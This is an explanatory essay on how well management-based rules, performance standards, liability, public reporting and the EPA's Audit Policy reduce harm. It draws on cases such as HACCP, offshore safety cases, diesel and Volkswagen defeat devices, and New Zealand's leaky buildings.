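In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A firm must list what could contaminate the food at each stage of production. It identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each one. It also decides how often to check the limits, what to do after a breach and how to prevent another. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, but the firm can start without their approval. The FDA imposed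 similar rules on fish processors.

The early results were encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that the prevalence of Salmonella in USDA samples fell by 10 to 60 per cent after the rule took effect, depending on the type of meat. The combined rate of illness from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

Yet compliance was poor. The USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them. The hazard analysis, on which everything else depends, was incomplete in 42. Three years after the fish rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it.

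These findings are hard to reconcile. An incomplete plan may still make a plant cleaner, or something other than the plans may have reduced the contamination. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the figures are a before-and-after comparison that doesn't control for other causes. The USDA had also combined HACCP with performance standards for Salmonella and its own sampling, so the testing might account for part of any real effect.

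The trouble was partly that inspectors had trained for a different job. The USDA always had staff in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a firm was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of the agency's largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA had far fewer people and visited each fish processor once a year to look at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork.

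The evidence on chemical safety rules has similar gaps. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 per cent fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997 as a positive sign. But OSHA adopted its planning rule in 1992 and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted its own in 1996, so neither rule was in place for about the first half of that period.

### Offshore safety cases and the problem of rare disasters

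In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. US offshore rules at the time consisted mainly of specific instructions. In 2006 the regulator had proposed a management-based rule that would make each operator run a safety management system, but it did not finalise the rule until six months after the explosion.

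Britain and Norway rely much more on such rules. A British operator must write a "safety case" showing that its safety plan rests on a rigorous analysis of the risks, and the regulator reviews it before the operator can begin work. Norway has a similar system. Both countries keep detailed rules for well-understood hazards. For example, Britain requires lifeboats to have places for 150 per cent of the people on board.

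The arrangements need very different amounts of labour. The National Academies reported in 2018 that the US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. Using checklists, they could visit several facilities in a day, and made more than 20,000 inspections a year. The British and Norwegian regulators had relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. British inspectors spent days on a platform, talking to workers and watching them work.

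There are no comparable figures on whether safety cases prevent disasters, mainly because disasters are too rare for a change in their rate to be easily measured. Suppose 500 hypothetical platforms each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year. The industry should then expect one catastrophe every 20 years, or one every 40 years if a new rule halves the risk.

If the rule worked, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe, compared with about 37 per cent if it did nothing. Either that record or a single explosion would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the rule works.

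A good safety record can be misleading, as it was in the Gulf of Mexico. Many observers thought US offshore regulation was working well before 2010, and a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion President Obama said that technology had made drilling significantly safer. According to the National Academies, the weaknesses of the specific rules were by then evident in theory but had not yet appeared in the accident data.

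Preventing falls and helicopter accidents is worthwhile, but counting these smaller accidents may be a poor way to judge the chance of a blowout, which can depend on several minor failures happening together. Near misses are a more promising measure because they may involve some of the same failures. The US offshore regulator has set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, though it still depends on people being willing to report.

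A rule's effect is also hard to isolate. Many offshore drillers are multinationals that had to run safety management systems in other countries before the US required one. If such a company has a good record in the Gulf of Mexico, the US rule may not have contributed to it.

The National Academies accept that these rules rest on a presumption that constant attention to how an organisation works should make disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it from the data. Alternatives aimed at rare disasters, such as specific instructions or liability rules, are just as hard to test against the accident record.

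### Plans that exist only on paper

Critics of management-based rules worry most that firms will complete paperwork without making their operations safer. People in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping", meaning extensive paperwork that has little to do with what happens on the rig. The National Academies also describe small chemical firms that stayed below the threshold for the rules by storing hazardous chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions, which increased the risk.

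A firm also has a reason to leave its worst problems out of the plan. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially one that is expensive to fix. These rules are justified by the fact that firms know more about their hazards than regulators do, but that same advantage lets firms hide what they know. Requiring an analysis can make a firm look for flaws, but it can't guarantee that the firm will record them.

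California provides the most direct evidence on what happens when employers comply only on paper. The state requires every business to run an injury prevention programme, which includes finding and fixing hazards, investigating injuries and training workers. John Mendeloff of the RAND Corporation, who led the first evaluation, called the effects "real, but not very large" (Medical Xpress, 2012). He thought they weren't larger mainly because inspectors often only reviewed the employer's written document.

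Injuries fell only at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking the programme's more specific requirements. About 5 per cent of inspections led to such citations, and injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Inspectors chose which businesses to cite, so this comparison is less reliable than a randomised one, but it suggests that the same rule can reduce injuries much more when inspectors check whether businesses are carrying it out.

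Defenders of management-based rules also conclude that paper compliance is a failure of enforcement and that capable inspectors can prevent it. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators say that their close contact with operators is essential to making the plans work, but no trial has tested this claim. The approach also takes a lot of staff time. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that, with its existing staff, it could need nearly a year to audit one operator's management system.

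Private auditors can do some of the work that regulators lack the staff for. The US offshore regulator requires operators to hire independent auditors within two years of starting their programmes and every three years after that. Auditors who specialise in one kind of plant may know it better than any official does. But auditors have a reason to please the firms that pay them, and the regulator has to judge the auditors as well as the operators.

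Regulators can also require a more detailed plan, which gives inspectors something firmer to check. PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, has moved toward this because of concerns about some operators' safety performance and about ambiguity in its rules. The British and Norwegian regulators have kept their requirements general because they fear that too much direction would discourage operators from taking responsibility for safety. Inspectors cannot enforce a vague requirement consistently, but a very detailed one removes the flexibility that justified asking for a plan.

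Not every firm wants that flexibility. Large pipeline companies tend to prefer management-based rules because they have the engineers to analyse their own risks. When PHMSA extended its planning requirements to local gas distribution, the rules reached hundreds of small utilities. Many of these complained that they lacked the staff to design a management system, and they preferred specific instructions. PHMSA worked with small operators to develop a computer program called SHRIMP (Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan) to help them comply.

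## Do outcome standards, liability and public reporting reduce harm?

Regulators who worry that firms comply only on paper can judge them by results instead. Performance standards and liability both do this, and public reporting lets neighbours, customers and journalists do it too. All three depend on an accurate record of the results, and the firm often produces that record itself.

### The case for leaving the method open

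The main argument for performance standards is that they can achieve the same result at lower cost. In a hypothetical example, two factories must each halve their emissions. Either could do so by fitting a filter for $5 million, but one could achieve the same cut by switching fuel for $1 million. Requiring both to fit filters would cost them $10 million in total, while setting an emissions limit would let them achieve the same reduction for $6 million. Officials would not need to know about the cheaper option. Firms can also invent better methods and use them without waiting for officials to rewrite the rule.

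Officials still need a result they can measure, and wording it involves a trade-off between making the rule easy to check and covering the actual danger. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, give the example of a regulator who could tell a railway to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Anyone can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but a dry bush four feet away may still be dangerous. The fire-hazard rule covers that bush, but the railway and the inspector are left to argue about what counts as a hazard.

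Cary Coglianese argues in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review) that the superiority of performance standards is largely theoretical, and he describes firms that complied honestly and still caused harm. US regulators once required medicine containers to resist children, but the containers that met the standard were also hard for adults to open. Many adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they put children and smaller adults at greater risk. Regulators took years to write a better test in both cases.

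### Diesel engines that passed the test

Firms can also deliberately design a product around the test. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited heavy-duty diesel engines' emissions of nitrogen oxide (NOx), which helps form smog. It checked engines in a 20-minute laboratory test that simulated stop-and-go driving in towns, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. The test averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, as Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

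Trucks spend much of their time on highways, but the test revealed little about emissions there. The EPA alleged that manufacturers had programmed their engines to run cleanly under test conditions and to switch to a fuel-saving mode at highway speed. In that mode, NOx emissions rose to as much as three times the limit. The agency discovered this in 1997, when it tested one company's engine.

Seven manufacturers with 95 per cent of the US market settled the following year. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put the number of affected engines at 1.3 million and their excess NOx in 1998 alone at 1.3 million tons, about 6 per cent of all NOx from vehicles and industry. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.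 The manufacturers agreed to spend over $1 billion, mostly on cleaner engines, but the civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine. Transport Topics reported in *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that they still denied polluting illegally.

The settlement added tests for truck engines. Eight years later, Volkswagen engineers began planning to evade the test for cars. The company admitted the details in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department.

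In 2006 the engineers were designing a diesel engine for the US, where a much stricter NOx limit was about to take full effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limit and still build a car that enough Americans would buy. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, using a published driving pattern. The engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the pattern and ran the car in a mode that met the limit. On the road, the car used weaker emission controls and sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as the limit allowed.

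Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did much the same with its larger engines. Its cars used a urea solution to clean their exhaust, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

To sell a car in the US, a manufacturer must submit its test results and describe any device that adjusts the emission controls. Volkswagen's staff described their technology to regulators in detail but left out the software that adjusted the emission controls. If they had disclosed it, the company would not have been allowed to sell the cars.

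In 2012 Volkswagen engineers investigating hardware failures suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They showed two supervisors a document explaining this, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, since drivers don't turn it during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen added this feature to cars that customers already owned, through an update that it presented as an improvement.

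Outsiders exposed the cheating when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and their NOx emissions reached about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in early 2014, and for more than a year its staff gave regulators false explanations and supposed fixes. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. The violations described in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* involved about 482,000 cars.

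Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties came to $4.3 billion for about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is roughly $7,300 per vehicle, more than 100 times the truck makers' penalty per engine. But a large fine deters people only if they think they might have to pay it. When engineers objected to the software in 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

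Banning such software is hard because carmakers can have legitimate reasons to adjust emission controls. US law, for example, allows some adjustments that protect the vehicle from damage. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims against five other carmakers, ruling that a device is a "defeat device" only if its purpose is to make the controls work differently when it detects a test. Lawyers for the car owners called this much narrower than the interpretation elsewhere in Europe (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). They intend to seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

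Regulators could avoid some of these arguments by also testing cars on ordinary roads, in conditions that manufacturers can't predict, because software can't switch modes for a test it doesn't detect.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Volkswagen evaded a precise emissions limit, whereas New Zealand's building code was so broad that officials often could not tell whether a building complied.

The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed instructions with a performance code, which took effect in 1993. Builders could follow officially approved methods or propose an "alternative solution", supported by tests, expert advice or a comparison with an approved method. The government wanted cheaper and more inventive construction, and an official inquiry later concluded that the Act had allowed both.

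From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. They had no eaves, and builders often fixed the cladding straight onto the timber frame. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into cracks and joints. Without a cavity behind the cladding, the water could not drain away. It rotted the frames, many of which were untreated timber.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repairs and related costs, as reported in Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*.

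*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) attributes much of the fault to how buildings were checked. The Act did not require inspections during construction, and the code contained little about keeping out moisture. Developers could seek approval from either the local council or a private certifier, but neither could judge how the new cladding would perform. Some councils also went easy on builders to attract development. Approval standards fell because developers could choose where to build and who approved their work.

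Layton warns against treating NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the reform. A fair estimate would leave out leaks that would have happened under the old rules and subtract any savings from cheaper construction. The figure is also in 2008 prices, and residential building prices had doubled since 1991. He thinks it is just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm.

The inquiries supported keeping a performance-based code. In 2004 the government replaced the system with a more conservative one that still specified the results required, as *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* recounts.

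### When liability is enough

Owners of leaky homes could sue, and that threat should have made builders more careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation will control a risk better.

| Consideration | Usually favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability | The firm generally knows better than officials what a precaution costs and achieves |
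| Whether the firm can pay for the harm | Regulation | A firm has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay |
| Whether victims will sue | Regulation | A firm has little reason to prevent harm that will not lead to a claim |
| Administrative cost | Liability | Courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while regulators must oversee firms that never cause any |

An invented example shows how limited assets weaken liability. Each year a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A safety system that would remove the risk for $50,000 a year is worth buying. A firm with $200 million in assets would buy it to avoid the expected $100,000 in damages. A firm with $10 million could lose only what it has, so it expects to pay $10,000 a year and does better without the system.

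Insurance can restore a firm's incentive to take precautions if the insurer can see those precautions and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, careless and careful firms pay the same premium.

Liability also weakens when victims cannot trace the harm. If only a fifth of the damage in the example led to successful claims, even the richer firm would expect to pay just $20,000 and would not buy the system. According to Shavell, firms can escape lawsuits when harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing, appears only after many years, or could have come from several sources. Harm from truck exhaust has all three features, and nobody can tell which engine, if any, caused a particular person's lung disease. A firm in this position also has a reason to avoid research that would make the connection between its product and the harm clearer.

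In New Zealand, the larger problem was defendants' lack of assets. By the time many owners sued, the builders and others responsible had gone into liquidation or could not be found. Everyone at fault was jointly and severally liable, so those who could pay had to cover the shares of those who could not. Councils could raise money through local taxes, so they were often the last party left to sue. Layton describes a later scheme in which central government and participating councils each paid a quarter of approved repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them. He warns that people take more risks when they expect taxpayers to step in.

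A New Zealand bill that passed its first reading in July 2026 would make each party responsible only for its own share of the cost, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). That change alone would leave owners to cover a bankrupt builder's share, so the bill also requires warranties for most new homes and professional indemnity insurance for designers and engineers.

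Shavell concluded that combining liability with regulation is often better than using either alone. In his view, complying with a regulation should not automatically protect a firm from liability, because firms with that protection would do no more than the regulation required. They might ignore risks that they understood and officials had missed.

### When fewer recorded injuries mean fewer reports

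Workers' compensation insurance removes some of the obstacles to liability by paying injured workers without requiring them to prove fault. Many insurers use "experience rating", which raises an employer's premium if its workers make more or costlier claims. The employer can therefore save money by preventing injuries.

In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that US workplace deaths would rise by as much as a third without the safety incentives that workers' compensation creates. Employers can hardly conceal deaths, so underreporting is unlikely to explain this result. Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007 and found moderate evidence that injuries fall with stronger experience rating, which ties an employer's insurance premiums more closely to its claims record.

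Smaller injuries are easier to hide. An employer can save on premiums either by preventing a back injury or by persuading the worker not to claim for it. Researchers who count claims cannot easily tell which has happened.

Official figures miss a large share of work-related injuries. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sets of records in Michigan and found that the national survey of employers missed 61 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68 per cent after allowing for cases missing from every source. Some of these omissions may be innocent, since employers can misunderstand the recording rules and an illness may appear long after the exposure that caused it.

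How managers treat safety also seems to matter. Tahira Probst and colleagues, in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. The logs showed about 3 injuries per 100 workers, while the claims showed about 11 that should have been recorded. Contractors whose workers described a good safety climate left out 47 per cent of eligible injuries, compared with 81 per cent for those with a poor climate. The worst workplaces could therefore look much safer in the logs than they were.

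Many employers also reward workers directly for a low injury count, for example with a bonus for a team that goes a month without an accident. A worker who reports an injury may then cost the whole team its bonus. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) estimated that 22 per cent of manufacturers had such schemes.

The case against bonuses is weaker than this reasoning suggests. The office found only two studies of whether bonuses affect reporting, and neither detected an effect. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters and found little sign that safety bonuses changed reporting. But reporting was 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined workers over injuries. Fear of reprisal, which many of the apprentices described, is a plausible explanation, though the survey can't show that discipline caused the lower reporting.

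Under-reporting can also help an employer avoid inspection, since OSHA has used reported injury rates to choose which workplaces to visit. Regulators can reduce the problem by relying more on deaths, hospital records and other evidence that employers don't control.

### Publishing pollution figures

Public reporting leaves it to the public, rather than regulators or courts, to penalize companies for what they report. In 1986 Congress required US manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical every plant had released. The EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limit on these releases, most of which are legal.

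In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The releases in the companies' own first reports then totaled 2.7 billion pounds, according to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*.

Reported releases of the chemicals covered throughout the period fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, including a 37 per cent drop in the first five years. Publicity probably contributed. The annual figures were used to compile national and local lists of the worst polluters, and executives wanted to get their companies off the next list. They looked for quick measures, such as better maintenance or a simple change of chemical. Once they had taken those, further reductions were slower and more expensive.

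However, the 46 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Like most national rules, the disclosure law left no unaffected group for comparison, and other rules changed in the same period. Air releases, which made up more than half the total, fell by 61 per cent, but Congress had tightened controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. The Inventory may have helped bring about those controls, because its alarming totals strengthened the case for them.

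A few plants can also move the national figures for reasons unrelated to publicity. In 1999, 50 of almost 21,000 manufacturing plants were responsible for 31 per cent of releases. Three paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal agreement with the EPA. In the mid-1990s, a large metal recycler raised its prices, and several plants sent their waste to landfill instead until the prices came down.

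The Inventory also totals releases by weight, regardless of toxicity. A company could improve its ranking by cutting a heavy but fairly harmless release, or by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as toxic. Somewhat reassuringly, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 per cent between 1995 and 1999, while total releases fell by 7 per cent. But releases of styrene and formaldehyde, two of the carcinogens released in the largest amounts, rose by more than a fifth.

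The Inventory omitted many of the largest sources until 1998, when the EPA extended it beyond manufacturing to metal mines and other industries. In 1999, the 108 metal mines reported releasing 4.0 billion pounds, mostly as waste disposed of on land, compared with 2.3 billion from about 20,700 manufacturing plants.

The most serious doubt is whether the reported figures were accurate. Plants did not have to report recycling that was part of the production process, so a plant could report less waste by describing its recycling that way. Graham and Miller cite one study that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes on paper. Errors also went the other way, and some paper mills' figures for methanol emissions rose tenfold when the mills adopted a new way of estimating them in 1994.

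To limit the cost to industry, Congress let companies estimate their releases by any of several methods. A plant could therefore comply every year without measuring what came out of its chimneys.

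## Do firms report their own violations when penalties are reduced?

Firms that keep records of their own violations can leave some out, so some regulators reduce penalties for firms that report themselves. The most studied example is the EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000. Firms have used it to disclose violations at tens of thousands of facilities, but many of these violations consist of missing paperwork, and researchers disagree about why firms disclose them.

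### What the EPA offers

The EPA divides a civil penalty into a "gravity" part, which reflects how serious the violation was, and an "economic benefit" part, which recovers whatever the firm gained by not complying. Under the EPA's current published terms, a firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity penalty. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, the gravity penalty is cut by 75 per cent. In both cases the EPA can still collect the economic benefit. The agency also does not recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that discloses a crime and meets the relevant conditions.

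A firm has 21 days to disclose a violation in writing, starting when any officer, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think there may be one. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days of discovery, and take steps to prevent another.

The policy excludes a violation if the same or a closely related one occurred at the same facility within the past three years, or if it is part of a pattern across the owner's facilities within the past five. It also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, that may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or that broke the terms of an order or settlement. The discovery must be voluntary, so a violation found through legally required monitoring doesn't qualify. The firm must also disclose the violation before a regulator would probably have learned of it independently or from a tip.

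The penalty cuts, deadlines and exclusions that the EPA published in January 2021 differ little from those of 2000. The bigger change came in 2015, when the agency moved most disclosures to an online portal that sorts them into two categories. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), if a firm failed to file certain chemical reports and meets every condition, the portal automatically confirms that it owes no penalty. For most other violations, the firm gets only a letter of acknowledgement, and the EPA decides whether to reduce the penalty if and when it considers enforcement. A firm that discloses illegal emissions may therefore wait indefinitely to learn what it will pay.

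EPA staff are supposed to screen the second category for crimes and imminent hazards, but half of the agency's ten regions told the Inspector General that they did not. One had no access to the portal, and two thought headquarters was doing the screening. The Inspector General's team also tried to count firms that had disclosed more than once, but found the portal's data too poor to identify repeat violations reliably. The EPA had no measures of whether the policy improved compliance. It agreed to adopt some, and to write screening guidance, by September 2023.

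More than 10,000 organisations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020. Before the portal opened, the EPA received about 300 disclosures a year. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022) put the annual average since 2016 at more than 540. According to the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*, the agency processed 538 that year, covering 957 facilities. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes agreements with new owners of facilities, who disclose outside the portal. Still, use of the policy seems to have been flat for a decade.

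### Mostly paperwork

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of their importance. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with the violations the agency pursued through its standard procedures over the same years, either administratively or in court.

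| | Audit Policy | Administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | about 92% | about 18% | about 4% |
| Violations of the community right-to-know law on hazardous chemicals | 72% | 11% | 2% |
| Average fine per violation, before any leniency | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Three of the 137 cases accounted for 1,493 of the violations, which could distort these shares. Reporting failures still made up more than 70 per cent when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. The fines are a cruder measure because about half of the standard records had no fine entered. Even if every blank meant a fine of zero, the average administrative fine would still be higher than the average Audit Policy fine.

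The telephone company GTE made the best-known disclosure, reporting that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA counted this as 511 violations. Such failures can matter, since firefighters would want to know what is inside a burning building, but they are not the toxic discharges that take up much of the agency's enforcement effort.

The way the EPA reduces fines could explain the pattern. If the total fine is F and a share x of it reflects the violation's gravity, a firm that reports and gets the full waiver pays only the part that recovers its economic benefit, (1 − x)F. A firm that stays silent expects to pay pF, where p is the chance of detection. Reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p. This condition does not depend on F, so raising every fine in proportion would not increase disclosure.

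GTE's gravity penalty was $2.38 million and its economic benefit only $52,264, because filing forms costs little. The gravity penalty was 98 per cent of the total, so disclosure paid if GTE thought the chance of detection was above about 2 per cent. A hypothetical factory that saved $900,000 by not installing pollution controls and faced a $600,000 gravity penalty would still owe the $900,000 after disclosing. It would do better to stay silent unless the chance of detection was above 60 per cent.

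This explanation fits the few figures available. Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown of the fine for only seven cases besides GTE's, and in five of them the economic benefit was 2 per cent or less of the total. But all of those firms had chosen to disclose, and a proper test would also need the breakdown for firms that did not.

Other explanations could also be true. A missing form may be easier to find than a leak. A firm that admits to illegal discharges may also give evidence to neighbours who want to sue, whereas a corrected reporting failure generally gives them no grounds for a lawsuit.

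The policy's conditions probably explain some of the gap too. They exclude the most harmful violations and any that a firm finds through compulsory monitoring, which is how many emissions breaches are discovered. In its reply to the Inspector General, the EPA said that other laws already require companies to report large spills immediately. The comparison with standard enforcement is therefore a little unfair, because some of the violations handled that way were not eligible for the Audit Policy. It still shows that firms mostly use the policy to disclose small violations. That had not changed much by 2020, when chemical-reporting failures made up more than half of all the violations disclosed since 1995.

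None of these figures include firms that, as in Stafford's model, fix what they find and tell nobody.

### Does the threat of inspection bring firms forward?

If the chance of detection matters as much as models of self-reporting imply, firms should disclose more when inspectors are active. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined this in *Turning Themselves In* (2005), later published as *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Using a large dataset of Audit Policy disclosures, they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for a "compliance incentive programme".

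Under these programmes, the EPA writes to the firms in an industry, invites them to audit themselves and warns that inspections will follow. In its letter to small steel mills, the EPA called the offer a "unique opportunity" to comply before regulators began inspecting such mills more often.

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, came to the opposite conclusion. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those that had not used the policy but that regulators caught breaking environmental law in the same period. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and disclosures were more likely to concern reporting than emissions or permits. He concluded that agencies can do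 relatively little to increase self-policing.

The choice of comparison group alone could produce this disagreement. Every company in Stretesky's control group had been caught, and inspections are a common way of catching companies. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 facilities have a violation and regulators have recently inspected 2,000 of them. An inspection triples a facility's chance of disclosing, from 2 to 6 per cent, and its chance of getting caught, from 5 to 15 per cent.

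| | Recently inspected | Not inspected | Share recently inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Disclosed a violation | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Caught by regulators | 300 | 400 | 43% |

Inspections tripled the rate of disclosure. A researcher will see a strong effect when comparing the disclosers with all facilities, but no effect when comparing them with the facilities that got caught.

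Stretesky had good reason to compare only firms known to have broken the law. A firm with no violations has nothing to disclose, so a control group drawn from all regulated firms would include many that could never have used the policy. His design therefore tests only whether violators that reported themselves had more contact with inspectors than violators that did not.

The two studies also measured different things. Stretesky counted companies, and a large company may own hundreds of plants, only one of which was recently inspected. Short and Toffel studied individual facilities, where a recent inspection is more likely to affect what managers do. They also included the compliance incentive programmes and covered a longer period than Stretesky's two years.

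Stretesky's comparison group does not always hide the effect, though. In 2005, he and Gabriel compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies that regulators had caught violating the act. Toffel and Short report that this study found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. It measured how often inspectors visited firms in the same industry or region, which may be closer to the risk managers perceive than a company's own history is.

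Some of the extra disclosures Short and Toffel found may not be caused by inspections, because inspectors tend to visit large plants and plants with poor records, which have more violations to disclose anyway. On balance, the evidence still suggests that enforcement increases disclosure. Stretesky's failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there is none, and it gives even less support to his conclusion that regulators can do little.

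### What happens after a firm comes forward

Disclosure is more useful to a regulator if the firms that disclose then behave better. Toffel and Short tested this using records of facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. This gave them 688 disclosers and about 19,300 others. They compared how the two groups' records changed.

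In the years after they came forward, disclosers received 21 per cent fewer inspections than their matches. The EPA had never promised this. Its official position was that auditing does not replace inspections, although one of its administrators told the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on participants. Inspections fell by 27 per cent for facilities that already had a clean record, but Toffel and Short found no sign of a reduction for facilities with recent violations. In hazardous waste regulation, by contrast, facilities with poor records gained more from disclosing than those with good ones, so the pattern may depend on the programme.

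Inspections of disclosers also became more than twice as likely to find no violations, compared with inspections of the matched facilities. "Twice as likely" must refer to odds, not probability, because 85 per cent of inspections already found no violations. Doubling the odds would raise that figure to about 92 per cent and cut the share of inspections that find a violation roughly in half.

Part of the apparent improvement may reflect more lenient inspections. Earlier research had found that inspectors are more forgiving toward firms they regard as cooperative, and reporting one's own violations is a good way to seem cooperative. To address this, Toffel and Short also examined abnormal events that released toxic pollution in a 2008 version of the study. These events fell among disclosers too, though again the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Their 2011 article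 likewise reports better environmental performance as well as better compliance. Lenient inspections can't prevent toxic releases, so these results make it more likely that the improvement was real.

These studies don't show that disclosing caused the improvement. The matching made the two groups similar in their official records but not in their reasons for acting. Suppose a plant hires a capable new environmental manager, who audits the site, reports the findings and then runs the plant better. The disclosure and the improvement would both result from the appointment, and the plant would have improved without the Audit Policy. A randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations, for example by sending the EPA's letters to a random half of an industry, but none of these studies used one.

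The cause hardly matters for deciding where to send inspectors. If disclosers with clean records comply better, the EPA can reasonably visit them less often and use the time elsewhere. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned, however, that firms might confess to minor violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. Toffel and Short's results suggest that the average discloser in their study period was not doing this, but a few firms could have done so without it showing in the average.

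### Leniency with a threat behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave a general account of how regulators can combine leniency and punishment. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should begin and end. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm resists and comes back down once the firm cooperates.

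They argue that punishing a firm that is trying to comply wastes money and breeds resentment, which makes the firm less willing to share information. But they also argue that persuasion works on a reluctant firm only if its managers believe the regulator will escalate. The more severe the sanctions available to the regulator, the more it can settle by persuasion. Firms will ignore an agency that can only persuade, and much the same happens when an agency's only sanction is too drastic to use.

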